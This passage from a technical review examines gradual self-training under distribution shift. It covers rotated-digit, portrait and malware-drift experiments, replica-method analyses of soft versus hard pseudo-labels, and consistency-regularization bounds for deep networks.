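The unregularized student stays near 55% throughout, as predicted. If each round kept its 10 epochs, the student took ten times as many training steps on the largest set as on the smallest, with no benefit. This is mild evidence that it did not simply need longer training, though the time an unregularized linear student needs can grow exponentially with the norm of its teacher's weights.

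The gap between the two students narrows from 37 points to 32, but only because the regularized student gets worse. Kumar and colleagues do not explain the decline. One possible reason is that the network can memorize 2,000 images with their labels and carry the labels from angle to angle, which is harder with 20,000. If so, this experiment would test memorization as much as adaptation to drift.

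### Digits that jump instead of turning

Kumar and colleagues tested a stream that slowly swaps old examples for very different new ones. They kept the same source and target digits but replaced the gradually rotated images between them with mixtures of the two. In step $i$ of 20, a share $i/20$ of the images came from the target angles (55° to 60°) and the rest from the source angles (0° to 5°). Although consecutive batches differed in only 5% of their images, gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, compared with 33.0% for direct self-training on the target.

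The first mixed batch contains a few images rotated by about 55°, and the source model mislabels about two thirds of them. No batch contains images at 20° or 30° from which the student could learn gradually. The student trains on mostly wrong labels for the rotated images from the beginning, and the share of these images grows with every step.

This control also distinguishes between the distance measures that the competing theories use. At each step of the mixture, 5% of the images turn by about 55°, an average of 2.75° per image. In the original experiment, every image turns by about 2.6° per step. The average rotations are almost the same, but self-training succeeds only in the original experiment.

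He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in the journal version of their analysis, advise spacing intermediate domains evenly along the shortest route between source and target in Wasserstein distance. If that distance is the plain average movement, the mixture is already a shortest route, because each step moves one twentieth of the images the whole way and the steps add up to the direct distance. The advice is useful only with a distance that penalizes one long move more than many short ones, and the worst-case distance in the margin theorem does this most strictly.

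### Portraits after 1973

Kumar and colleagues also extended the portrait experiment further in time, using 20,000 intermediate images instead of 14,000 and the next 2,000 as the target. The accuracy of gradual self-training fell from 83.8% to 60.6%, while direct self-training reached 56.5% and self-training on all the unlabelled data reached 57.4%. None of the three methods did far better on this later target than the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

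Accuracy fell 23 points over three more batches, after falling about 14 over the first seven. The paper does not diagnose the drop. The portraits' appearance may have changed too fast for one batch, earlier mistakes may have piled up as in the doubling example, or the class shares may have moved too far. Without true labels, a user of the method would have had no direct way to notice the drop. The main result for portraits therefore depends partly on where the target period ends.

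### Leaving out uncertain examples

Removing the 10% filter did not change the ranking of the methods, but it lowered the accuracy of gradual self-training from 87.9% to 80.3% on the digits and from 83.8% to 81.7% on the portraits.

*Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (2022) gives a reason uncertain examples do so much harm. With hard labels and the log loss, an example influences the model most when the model is unsure. For two classes, this influence is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the student's probability for the pseudo-label. An example at $p=0.55$ has 45 times the influence of one at $p=0.99$, and its label is much more likely to be wrong.

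A fixed threshold, such as 90% confidence, can work for a single target domain, but according to the same paper it is insufficient for a sequence of several. For instance, after one step of the sliding example from the margin theorem, the teacher labels both classes correctly, but with a probability of 0.62 for the negative class and 0.82 for the positive class. A threshold of 0.7 would discard all the negative examples, which were the ones that showed the boundary had to move.

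A filter that rejects more examples therefore lets in fewer wrong labels but leaves the student untrained on more of the data, usually the part near the boundary. Suppose a teacher mislabels 120 images in a batch of 2,000, and the filter drops the 200 images with the least confident predictions, including 70 of the mislabelled ones. The error rate among the remaining labels falls from 6% to 2.8%, but the student also loses 130 correct labels from the region where they would help most.

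Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, bound the target error with separate terms for the share of inputs that the filter rejects and the error rate among the pseudo-labels it accepts. Further terms cover the size of the shift, the number of examples and regularization. The analysis supports filters that drop a fixed percentage, like the 10% rule of 2020, because they keep the share of rejected inputs fixed even if the model's overall confidence changes, while still lowering the error among the rest. Under their conditions, the effects of rejected inputs and wrong pseudo-labels accumulate only logarithmically, more slowly than in the earlier bounds.

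The proof needs either few examples near the boundary or a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose predictions at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. When a class drifts across the boundary, the model is no longer well calibrated, because it becomes more confident in the wrong label as the class moves further away.

### Newer results on the same data

Recent papers still use these benchmarks, often with hard labels. Wang and colleagues, for example, combine hard labels with dropout and batch normalization in their dynamic-weighting method. They report accuracy of 97.6% on rotated digits, 87.1% on the portraits and 74.2% on Cover Type, compared with 83.8%, 82.6% and 73.5% for plain gradual self-training.

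Those three baseline figures are identical to the 2020 removal test's results with both regularization and hard pseudo-labels. The digits in that test were rotated by 60°, while Wang and colleagues rotated theirs by 45° and used a larger network, so the 14-point gain on the digits is not a fair comparison. The gain on Cover Type is less than one point. Wang and colleagues also list 83.6% in one table and 88.1% in another for what appears to be the same digit test without real intermediate data, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

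Their experiments show more reliably how much real intermediate data helps. With only the source and target digits, the method reached 81.5%. One real intermediate domain raised this to 95.9%, and three more added only another point. On the portraits, four intermediate domains together added less than two points.

The method in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation* moves the labelled source examples towards the target in small steps and trains the classifier on the moved examples, using their original labels instead of pseudo-labels. This avoids compounding label errors but assumes that moving an example doesn't change its class.

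| Method | Portraits | Digits, 45° | Digits, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged source model | 71.2 | 58.4 | 36.8 |
| Gradual self-training, 4 intermediate domains | 76.1 | 59.2 | 39.9 |
| Wang and colleagues' dynamic weighting | 84.3 | 60.3 | 43.9 |
| Moving the labelled source examples | 86.4 | 72.1 | 51.0 |

The digit results are much lower than those of 2020. Gradual self-training reaches 39.9% at 60° here and 87.9% in the original experiment. The dynamic-weighting method reaches 60.3% at 45°, against 97.6% in its own paper. All the methods in this comparison take fixed, compressed representations of the images as input, so they cannot learn new features from the pixels of rotated digits. The comparison also uses only four intermediate domains, while the 2020 experiment used 21 batches. The set-up matters more than the choice among recent methods, and a result on rotated MNIST is hard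 to interpret without the angle, the number of batches and the input.

None of these newer comparisons repeats the test of soft against hard labels under gradual shift, so the evidence these benchmarks provide on that question still dates mainly from 2020.

### Malware that changes from month to month

Gradual self-training suits malware detection because attackers keep changing their programs to escape detection, and analysts may take a long time to label new samples. *ADAPT* describes tests on five collections of Android apps, Windows programs and PDF files, the longest covering 2012 to 2018. In most of the tests, the model retrains every month.

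The method uses hard pseudo-labels but departs from the 2020 recipe by keeping the original labelled data in the training set and adding altered copies of examples. It also uses mixup, a form of regularization that blends pairs of examples and their labels. Blending can produce fractional labels such as 0.7, which reflect the proportions of the blend and not the teacher's confidence.

It also has a separate confidence threshold for each class, because the model is less sure of malware than of harmless software. Each month, the threshold for class $c$ becomes

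$$\tau_c^{\text{new}}=\lambda\,\mu_c+(1-\lambda)\,\tau_c$$

where $\tau_c$ is a base value, $\mu_c$ is the model's average confidence on the new inputs that it assigns to that class, and $\lambda$ sets how closely the threshold follows it. The best base values were 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless software and only 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. A single high threshold for both classes would leave out much of the malware that had changed, as in the sliding example. For a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees), this raised the share of missed malware from 26.6% to 31.2% over six months of Android data.

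The table shows results for XGBoost, a widely used model also based on decision trees. The score is F1, which combines the share of malware the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The last column shows a model retrained on true labels, without the altered and blended examples.

| Data | Never updated | Self-training | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (Android, 2019–2021) | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
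| APIGraph (Android, 2012–2018) | 66.5 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| BODMAS (Windows) | 99.2 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| EMBER (Windows) | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| PDF files | 97.9 | 98.6 | 99.2 |

Self-training helps on all five, but where drift is severe it closes about half the gap or less. Some older self-training methods did much worse than models that never update, and one labelled about 92% of the harmless Windows programs in EMBER as malware. Researchers call this kind of error amplification "self-poisoning".

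On APIGraph, the improved XGBoost model missed 22% of the malware instead of 43%, but it also raised false alarms on 2.3% of harmless apps instead of 1.0%. The low threshold for malware let in harmless apps mislabeled as malware, and these errors grew over time, especially after four years.

Removing mixup lowered the neural network's score on the first six months of APIGraph from 85.2% to 81.5%, but barely changed the scores of the two tree-based models. This fits the idea that a flexible network needs regularization more than some other models do. The tests do not compare hard pseudo-labels with soft ones.

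One experiment comes closer to strict gradual self-training because the model loses access to the original labelled data after the first round. On Drebin, this version still beat the unchanged model by 11.3 points in the first year and was less than two points behind the version that kept the data. On APIGraph, it beat the unchanged model by only 0.8 points in the first 18 months. Over a longer period, its average score fell to 61.2%, below the unchanged model's 66.5%. True labels in every round seem to prevent a slow decline over several years.

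Tuning also required some true labels from after the drift had begun. The researchers chose the thresholds and other settings on validation data that came later than the training data, with up to 200 trials per method. Kumar and colleagues had used only source labels.

A few new labels help a lot. With true labels each month for the 50 apps whose predictions were least certain, XGBoost scored 81.3% on Drebin without pseudo-labels. Adding pseudo-labels for the remaining apps raised the score to 81.7%.

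## Soft labels and many small updates: where soft labels win

In the 2020 experiments, soft labels cut accuracy on the rotated digits from 84% to 44%. Takahashi finds nearly the opposite for a linear classifier on clusters that stay still, where soft labels with a small penalty on the weights do best over many rounds. The analysis covers finite batches, so it includes the noise from each new batch, which the calculations for rotating clusters left out because they assumed unlimited data.

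### The setting and the replica method

Two Gaussian clusters lie on opposite sides of the origin, each centred at distance 1 from it, with variance $\Delta$ in every direction. A linear classifier first trains on labelled examples. In each later round, the current classifier labels a fresh unlabelled batch, and a student trains to convergence on that batch alone. The student minimizes the log loss, summed over the batch, plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. A threshold can remove examples with small scores. The number of dimensions and the batch size grow together, with a fixed number $\alpha$ of unlabelled examples per dimension. In this limit, chance differences between data sets average out, and a few numbers describe the student completely.

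Takahashi finds these numbers with the replica method from statistical physics. It treats the trained student as the most likely state of a random system, whose average behaviour depends on $1/Z$, where $Z$ is a normalizing constant that changes with the data. Averaging $1/Z$ directly is too hard, but $1/Z$ is the limit of $Z^{n-1}$ as $n$ goes to 0. For whole numbers $n$, the power stands for several copies of the student trained on the same data, and the average over the data can be computed. The method solves the problem for whole $n$, assumes that all the copies behave alike, and extends the formula to $n=0$.

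Nobody has proved that the last step is valid in general, so Takahashi calls the results predictions. Other researchers have often rigorously confirmed replica results for convex problems like this one. In Takahashi's simulations with 8,192 dimensions and 16 rounds, the weights and scores closely followed the predicted distributions.

According to the analysis, each of the student's weights behaves like

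$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\hat m+\sqrt{\hat\chi}\;\xi+\hat R\,w_{\text{old}}}{\hat Q+\lambda}$$

The term $\hat m$ is the signal, a push towards the true line between the centres. The next term is noise from the particular examples in the batch, where $\xi$ is a standard normal random number. The third carries over the teacher's weight $w_{\text{old}}$. In the denominator, $\hat Q$ measures how firmly the batch fixes the weights (Takahashi calls it confidence), and $\lambda$ shrinks the result. A student improves when it gains more from the signal than it loses to the noise.

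### Signal adds up faster than noise

The squared loss makes the effect of a small penalty easy to see. Let $\hat S$ be the sum of $xx^\top$ over the batch, divided by the number of dimensions. The soft-label formula from the rotating clusters then becomes

$$w'=(\hat S+\lambda I)^{-1}\hat S\,w\ \approx\ w-\lambda\,\hat S^{-1}w$$

So $\lambda$ multiplies everything the student learns from the batch, whether useful or accidental. The useful part turns the boundary, as it did for the rotating clusters, and is the same in every round. The accidental part depends on which examples are in the batch, so its direction changes from round to round and much of it cancels.

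If the penalties over $T$ rounds add up to a fixed total $c$, then $\lambda=c/T$, and the useful parts add up to an amount proportional to $c$, however large $T$ is. The accidental parts each have a variance proportional to $\lambda^2$, so their total variance is proportional to $T\lambda^2=c^2/T$. With ten times as many rounds and a tenth of the penalty in each round, the boundary turns equally far with a tenth of the noise variance. Takahashi derives the same orders for more general losses and describes the updates as almost noiseless.

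This is not possible with hard labels. Even with no penalty, a hard-label student trained with squared loss does not recover its teacher's weights, so neither its steps nor the noise in them shrinks as $\lambda$ decreases.

For equal classes and squared loss, Takahashi also obtains the speed. Each round multiplies the squared tangent of the angle between the weights and the true direction by about $e^{-\lambda/\tau}$, with

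$$\tau=\tfrac12\,\Delta(1+\Delta)(\alpha-1)$$

Unlimited data would give $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha-1$. A small batch fixes the weights less firmly, so the same penalty moves them further.

The table gives the percentage error of four kinds of student in this squared-loss model, for $\Delta=0.75^2$ and two unlabelled examples per dimension in each batch. The classes are equally common. The first teacher is 45° off and has an error of 17.3%. The best possible error is 9.1%.

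| Student | 1 round | 10 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, no penalty | 23.1 | 46 | 50 |
| Hard labels, very strong penalty | 13.1 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Soft labels, very strong penalty | 12.8 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Soft labels, $\lambda=0.1$ | 16.4 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Soft labels, $\lambda=0.01$ | 17.2 | 16.0 | 10.4 |

The unpenalized hard-label student tracked rotating clusters well when data were unlimited, but with two examples per dimension it fits so much noise that its accuracy falls to chance. The two students with a very strong penalty make most of their gains in one round and then stop improving, because they relearn the weights almost from scratch each round from a single small batch. The students with small penalties improve slowly at first but combine information from many batches. With $\lambda=0.01$, the error settles at 9.2% after about 300 rounds.

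In this example, students that take large steps do slightly better with soft labels than with hard ones, because a soft score gives more influence to examples far from the boundary. Step size therefore matters more here than the kind of label, and the advantage of soft labels is that they permit small steps.

### Few rounds or many

For the paper's own figures, Takahashi uses the log loss and searches for the penalty and threshold that minimize the error after the last of $T$ rounds. The search caps the penalty at 0.1 because very strong penalties make finite simulations unreliable. The results are a best case, since the search uses the true error, which a user without labels could not measure.

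When $T$ is small, the best penalty is at its cap and a threshold lowers the error a great deal. The threshold helps most when the first classifier is poor and each batch is large. The pseudo-labels that pass the threshold have large scores, so they are close to hard labels, and the student fits labels that are probably right. *Statistical and Algorithmic Insights for Semi-supervised Learning with Self-training* also proves that rejecting low-confidence examples helps on such clusters.

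When $T$ is large, the threshold makes little difference and the best penalty falls as a power of $T$. The pseudo-labels then mainly keep each student close to its teacher, while the small penalty slowly turns the boundary. With equal classes, the final error almost matches that of a classifier trained with true labels on the same total number of examples. For batches of two examples per dimension and 64 rounds, that total would be about 128 examples per dimension.

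The evidence on label type is less direct than the evidence on step size. The figures for the two regimes start from ordinary sigmoid soft labels, which become harder only through the threshold. A later calculation lets the labels sharpen from round to round. The best rate of sharpening is large when there are few rounds and falls as the number of rounds grows, which supports using harder labels for few rounds and softer labels for many.

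### Why the penalty cannot be zero

Small penalties work well, but with no penalty, soft labels and more examples than dimensions, the student ends up with exactly its teacher's weights, as in the two-point example. In the formula for each weight, the signal and noise terms are then both zero and $\hat R$ equals $\hat Q$. Takahashi therefore assumes a positive penalty throughout.

With fewer examples than dimensions, many students fit the soft labels exactly, and the result depends on which one training finds. In Takahashi's figures, performance is very poor when batches are too small, and the squared-loss formula breaks down at one example per dimension. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) prove results for linear regression with fewer examples than dimensions, where each student is the shortest weight vector that fits its teacher's scores on a fresh batch.

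That student is the projection of its teacher onto the directions that the batch spans. With half as many examples as dimensions, each round removes about half of the noise variance. It also removes some of the signal, but less if the inputs vary strongly along the signal direction. In one case that their formulas cover, the inputs have variance 25 along the signal direction and 1 along all others, and the signal strength and label noise variance are both 1. The squared error starts at 1.07 and falls to 0.70 and 0.62 over two rounds. It then rises to 0.71, 0.91 and 1.18, ending higher than it started.

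The useful number of rounds is therefore small, even without a penalty. Wu, Yang and Sun give a criterion that estimates the error as the rounds proceed, so a user can choose from the data when to stop. The later rise in error matters less for classifiers, because it comes from the weights getting shorter along the signal direction, which changes no predicted class when the boundary passes through the origin. In the same example, the ratio of noise to signal keeps falling until it reaches a floor.

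### Unequal classes

Shorter weights cause errors when one class is more common, because the penalty applies to the weights but not to the offset. With squared loss and soft labels, the student's average score on the batch must equal its teacher's average score. As the weights shrink, the offset has to make up a growing share of that average, which favours the larger class.

Suppose 20% of the examples are positive and $\Delta=0.75^2$ again. A least-squares fit to true labels of $\pm1$ has a weight of 0.53 along the line between the centres and an offset of $-0.28$, so its boundary lies about halfway between the origin and the positive centre at 1. If repeated rounds shrink the weight to 0.2, the offset must move to $-0.48$ to keep the average score at $-0.6$. The boundary then lies at 2.4, and the classifier misses 97% of the positive examples even though its weights still point in the right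 direction.

To limit this, the best penalty becomes very small, so the boundary does not finish turning. Takahashi shows this for runs of 64, 256 and 1,024 rounds in which the smaller class makes up 20% or 40% of the data. Even when the smaller class makes up 49.5%, the final error stays slightly above that of a classifier trained on true labels.

Takahashi proposes two remedies and combines them. Pseudo-label annealing moves the labels gradually from soft towards hard. In round $t$ the teacher's score is multiplied by

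$$\gamma^{(t)}=1+at,\qquad a>0$$

before the sigmoid turns it into a label. Early rounds use nearly plain soft labels, which turn the boundary with little noise, and later rounds ask for larger scores, which counteracts the shrinking. Bias fixing keeps the offset at the value that the first classifier learned from true labels. With both remedies and no threshold, self-training almost matches training on true labels even when the smaller class is only 20% of the data.

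Bias fixing needs enough labelled data for a good first offset. It would also be a poor choice under many kinds of drift. In the example for the margin theorem, both classes slid to the right and only the offset had to change.

### Noisy labels on one fixed data set

Takanami and colleagues apply the replica method to a different use of pseudo-labels, called self-distillation. Every round uses the same data set, in which a random share of the original labels has been flipped. The first classifier trains on these noisy labels and relabels the same inputs, and a student of the same size then trains on the new labels. The regularization penalty and the label sharpness can differ between rounds, and the analysis chooses the best values for both.

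Most of the gain comes from hard pseudo-labels, because they remove noise. If 40% of the original labels are wrong and the first classifier mislabels 20% of the inputs, its hard labels already halve the label noise in the student's training data.

In their maps of the gain from one round, where 40% of the examples belong to the smaller class and the variance is 1, error falls by between almost nothing and about two percentage points. The maps for hard and soft labels look much alike. Soft labels have a clear advantage when there is little label noise or little data, but the total gain is small in those cases.

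The analysis of several rounds uses a model's linear scores as labels, so it can't be used to compare hard labels with soft ones. It assumes equal classes, a variance of 0.5, and 40% wrong labels. With at least ten examples per dimension, three rounds nearly match a classifier trained on clean labels. With fewer than about 0.2 examples per dimension, even ten rounds barely help, because the first classifier is too poor to correct anything. The largest gains come between these two ranges, where the classifier keeps improving slowly over more rounds.

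Too many rounds can undo the gain. For equal classes and an extremely strong penalty, Takanami and colleagues derive the error after endlessly many rounds on $\alpha$ examples per dimension:

$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{\frac{\alpha-\Delta^2}{\Delta(\alpha+\Delta)}}\right)\ \text{ if }\alpha\ge\Delta^2,\qquad 50\%\ \text{ if }\alpha<\Delta^2$$

The rate of label noise does not appear in this limit. Each round is then a step of the power iteration described for the rotating clusters, so the weights end up along the direction in which the sample varies most, whatever the original labels were. If the clusters are wide and examples are few, that direction is unrelated to the classes. The table gives the values of the formulas with one example per dimension.

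| Variance $\Delta$ | Wrong labels | First classifier | After one round | After endless rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 35.0% | 27.0% | 15.9% |
| 1.2 | 30% | 37.7% | 35.9% | 50% |

Stopping early did nearly as well as the best full penalty schedule they found. That schedule starts with very strong penalties and then switches to none, which for soft labels is another way to stop. They also found, as Takahashi did, that fixing the offset helps when the classes are unequal.

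To test these predictions on photographs, Takanami and colleagues took the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, flipped 40% of the labels, and retrained only the last layer of a pretrained image network. With ResNet-18, which has 512 features per image, one round of self-distillation gained about 5% at moderate amounts of data and almost nothing when data were plentiful. Hard labels achieved a substantial part of the gain, and soft labels contributed more as data became scarcer. The larger ResNet-50 had a better baseline and gained less. The theory also predicts that the gain shrinks again for very small samples, but the experiment could not use few enough images to test this.

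This success says little about drift, because random flips are scattered and a teacher's mistakes under drift seldom are.

### What changes when the clusters move

Takahashi's result and the 2020 claim that hard labels are needed concern different problems. Takahashi's soft-label student has an added penalty and trains for hundreds of rounds on clusters whose centres stay fixed, while the 2020 theory considers a soft-label student with no added penalty. Takahashi's result on the boundary's direction still holds if the class proportions or cluster widths change between rounds, but it does not cover moving centres.

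The following estimates for moving centres are inferred from the squared-loss model, and neither paper tested them. When the clusters move, a student has few rounds to correct its error before the data change. With the settings of the first table, the soft-label student with $\lambda=0.1$ can correct at most about 2.6° per round, and the one with $\lambda=0.01$ only about 0.3°, so neither could follow clusters that turn 3° per batch. The two students with very strong penalties would trail by only 1° or 2°, and their errors would stay close to 12.0% with hard labels and 11.4% with soft ones. If the clusters turned by only 0.1° per batch, the ranking would reverse. The student with $\lambda=0.1$ would have an error of about 9.5%, because the benefit of averaging over many batches would outweigh its small lag.

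A tracker cannot easily create more rounds from the same data. If it reuses one batch, the accidental part of each update is the same every time, so it no longer cancels. If it splits the batch, each piece may contain fewer examples than dimensions.

The closest existing evidence is the 2020 test on drifting Gaussian clusters. Hard labels beat soft ones there over ten batches of five examples per dimension. This result agrees with the inference, but the test did not vary the penalty or the speed of drift.

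A better test would repeat this experiment and the rotated digits, keeping the path and batch size fixed but varying the number of batches, so that the drift per batch ranges from several degrees to a small fraction of a degree. At each speed, it would compare hard, sharpened and plain soft labels, each with its own best weight penalty. If step size explains the difference, the best penalty should fall and the best labels should become softer as the drift per batch shrinks. If plain soft labels still lose at the slowest speeds with a well-chosen penalty, the 2020 result depends on something the linear model leaves out.

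## Neighbouring examples that outvote a wrong label

The linear students so far corrected their teachers because of a penalty on the weights or because a straight boundary could not fit the labels exactly. A flexible network may be able to fit every label, including the wrong ones, so it needs another constraint. Consistency regularization adds one by penalizing the student whenever a small change to an input changes its predicted class. If most of the images near a mislabelled one have the right label, the student cannot fit the wrong label without either contradicting those labels or incurring the penalty.

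*Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this outvoting makes a student more accurate than its teacher. The analysis covers deep networks and does not need Gaussian data.

### Neighbourhoods that grow

The theory starts from a set $\mathcal B(x)$ of allowed changes to an input $x$. For an image, this could be everything within a small distance $r$ of the image itself or of an altered copy, such as a crop. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap. Let $\mathcal N(V)$ contain all neighbours of the examples in a set $V$, including $V$ itself, and let $P_i$ measure shares of class $i$. The class satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if every $V$ that makes up at most a share $a$ of it has

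$$P_i(\mathcal N(V))\ \ge\ \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

With $c=5$, the neighbourhood of any 2% of the class covers at least 10% of the class. A second condition keeps the classes apart by requiring that an allowed change move only a small share $\mu$ of the examples across the true boundary.

Both conditions concern the whole distribution, but a finite training set may contain no two examples close enough to count as neighbours. One of Wei and colleagues' examples is a Gaussian cloud whose points lie about 1 from its centre. In 100 dimensions, neighbours in this cloud are at most 0.1 apart, while two randomly drawn points are about 1.4 apart. The correction therefore relies on the network also behaving consistently between its training examples. Wei and colleagues prove that the number of unlabelled examples needed for this grows only polynomially with the dimension, provided some network separates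 the classes by a wide margin.

### A class of 100 images, 10 of them mislabelled

Suppose the teacher mislabels 10 images in a class of 100, the expansion factor is 5, and the student always gives neighbours the same answer. If the student repeats 4 of the teacher's mistakes, those 4 images have a neighbourhood of at least 20 images, and the student must get all 20 wrong. The teacher mislabelled at most 4 of the 20, because any image that both get wrong is one of the 4 repeated mistakes. The student therefore gets at least 16 images wrong that the teacher labelled correctly.

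The student therefore contradicts 22 of the teacher's labels, 16 correct ones and the 6 wrong ones that it corrected. A student that classifies every image correctly contradicts only the 10 wrong labels, so it fits the teacher's labels better. In general, a consistent student that repeats $v$ of the mistakes contradicts at least $10+(c-2)v$ labels, so the fully correct student fits best whenever the factor $c$ is above 2.

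Real students are not perfectly consistent. Wei and colleagues therefore minimize

$$\frac{c+1}{c-1}\,L(G,G_T)+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,R(G)-\mathrm{Err}(G_T)$$

where $L(G,G_T)$ is the share of examples on which the student $G$ contradicts its teacher $G_T$, $R(G)$ is the share on which some allowed change alters the student's answer, and $\mathrm{Err}$ is the true error. The last term is a constant and does not affect training. It is there because a longer version of the count above proves that the whole expression is never smaller than the student's true error.

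In the example, the weights are 1.5 and 2.5. If $\mu=0$, a student that is right on every image scores $1.5\times10-10=5$, counted in images. An exact copy of the teacher has 10 errors, so it scores at least 10. The best student scores 5 or less and so makes at most 5 errors. The same comparison gives the general bound:

$$\mathrm{Err}(G)\ \le\ \frac{2}{c-1}\,\mathrm{Err}(G_T)+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

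This guarantees an improvement only if $c$ is above 3. The teacher's accuracy also limits the usable factor, because a set that makes up 10% of a class cannot grow more than tenfold. The table gives the best possible guarantee when $\mu=0$ and the teacher is equally accurate on every class.

| Teacher's error | Largest usable factor | Bound on the student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% |
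| 10% | 10 | 2.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 26% |
| 33.3% or more | 3 or less | no improvement |

Examples near the true boundary quickly weaken the guarantee. With a factor of 5, each percentage point of $\mu$ adds 2.5 points to the bound, so at $\mu=2\%$ the bound no longer guarantees any improvement over a teacher with 10% error.

Over many rounds, the multiplier on the old error determines whether the bound keeps growing. In the margin theorem it was never below 2, so the bound grew exponentially. Here it is below 1. Suppose $c=5$ and $\mu=0$, and each shift in the data makes the current model mislabel a further 4% of each class. Each round's bound is then half the sum of the previous bound and the new 4%, so it settles at 4%.

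The assumption is demanding under drift, though. A linear teacher's mistakes form a slice at the edge of a class, and in a round Gaussian cluster such a slice has fewer neighbours than any other set of its size. For a slice of 10% to grow fivefold, points up to 1.28 standard deviations apart must count as neighbours. In the rotating clusters whose centres lie at distance 2 from the origin, about 8% of the points would then be close enough to the best boundary for an allowed change to cross it. The resulting error bound is about 26%, which is worse than the teacher's error. With the centres at distance 4, the bound is about 5%.

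### When the mistakes fill a cluster

Now suppose the 10 mislabelled images form a separate group, far from the other 90. The group's neighbourhood is the group itself, so its expansion factor is 1. Training then favours a student that repeats all 10 mistakes, because that student is perfectly consistent and fits every label, while one that corrects them disagrees with 10 labels.

Consistency can also add errors, because it spreads whichever label has the majority in each connected group. A consistent student has to give all 10 images in the isolated group the same answer. If the teacher mislabelled 6 of them, the wrong answer contradicts 4 of the teacher's labels and the right one contradicts 6, so the student learns the wrong answer and makes 10 errors where the teacher made 6. If the teacher had mislabelled 4, the student would have made no errors.

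This pattern occurs in practice when a language model supplies the first labels. In *Where LLM Annotators Fail* (2026), a language model labels a small sample of the nodes in a graph, and a network then extends the labels to the rest. The labels for a class can be reliable in one region of the graph and unreliable in another, and each round of extension reinforces the errors. The paper's method therefore sets a separate acceptance threshold for each cluster, while most methods use one per class.

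The danger is greater when the labels change during training, because the model can then learn to increase agreement without becoming more accurate. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) attributes the collapse of a self-trained language model to this, and finds that labels from a fixed earlier version of the model keep training stable.

### How this differs from a limit on the weights

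A linear model is consistent within a distance $r$ of the examples if its boundary is at least $r$ from them, so consistency requires a margin. The rule doesn't limit the size of the weights, but the student cannot satisfy it by scaling them up, because scaling leaves its answers unchanged. In the two-point example, the unregularized student tripled its weights and kept a boundary 1/3 away from the points of the middle batch. If $r=0.7$, no student with that boundary is consistent. Every consistent student that fits the labels has a boundary at least 0.7 from both points, and each point moves only 2/3, so the student classifies the last batch correctly.

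Consistency also allows more freedom in choosing neighbours. A limit on the weights treats all directions in the input space alike, whereas a crop or a change of brightness can move an image far in pixel space without changing what it shows. Stronger alterations enlarge the neighbourhoods and raise $c$, which helps until they start turning one class into another.

In the proof, hard labels give every example one vote. The counting argument needs equal votes because each correct label that the student contradicts must count as much as each mistake that it corrects. Soft labels would weight the votes by confidence. Suppose a connected group of 10 images belongs to class +1, and the teacher gives that class a probability of 0.6 on six of them and 0.1 on the other four. With hard labels, the right class wins six to four. A consistent student trained on the soft labels fits their average, 0.40,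 and chooses the wrong class. If the teacher instead gave class +1 a probability of 0.95 on four images and 0.40 on the other six, the hard vote would be wrong and the soft average, 0.62, would be right.

Hard labels are therefore safer when the teacher is confidently wrong, which happens once a class has drifted well past the boundary. Training with soft labels can still change the student, because an exact copy of the teacher would break the consistency rule wherever the old boundary cuts through the data.

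### Labels that spread between subpopulations

Wei and colleagues assume that the teacher is already mostly right on the data the student learns from. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, drop this condition and allow the teacher to be wrong on the entire target. In their setting, each class consists of several subpopulations, and the target may contain different ones from the source. For the class "dog", the source might show poodles eating dog food and the target Labradors eating meat.

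The student fits the teacher's hard labels on the source only, but must be consistent on both source and target. If the source and target parts of a subpopulation are connected through neighbours, a consistent student has to give both parts the same answer, and the source labels decide which. The target error is then at most

$$\max\!\Big(\frac{c+1}{c-1},\,3\Big)\,\frac{8r\mu}{\gamma}$$

In this formula, $r$ is the largest factor by which a subpopulation's share grows from source to target, and $\gamma$ is the margin, as a share of examples, by which the teacher predicts the right class more often than any other within each source subpopulation. The formula does not include the teacher's accuracy on the target. For a two-class teacher that is right on 75% of every source subpopulation, $\gamma$ is 0.5. If the subpopulations' shares stay the same and $c$ is at least 2, the bound is $48\mu$,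 so it is useful only when very few examples lie near the true boundary. A subpopulation can still end up entirely mislabelled, because the theorem limits only the total share of such cases.

Cai and colleagues extend the result to a source and target that are not adjacent but are connected by a third, unlabelled data set. The intermediate batches in gradual self-training play this role. An upright 3 and a 3 rotated by 60° are far apart, but a chain of 3s at angles in between can pass the label from one to the other. The 2020 experiment that slowly swapped upright digits for rotated ones had no digits at the angles in between.

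In this theory, the student trains on all the unlabelled data at once, and the order does not matter. In the main 2020 digit experiment, pooling the batches did far worse than taking them in order. That experiment had no consistency penalty, so the result does not contradict the theorem, but it suggests that a network will not spread labels along the chain without such a penalty.

Pooling the batches also requires each input to keep the same class throughout the shift. In the sliding example from the margin theorem, the negative class reaches the positive class's starting point after four steps. The pooled batches therefore form one chain joining both classes, and a consistent student would give every example the same label. Likewise, a 6 turned far enough becomes a 9. When the correct boundary moves, the student has to take the batches in order and apply the consistency rule within each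 one.

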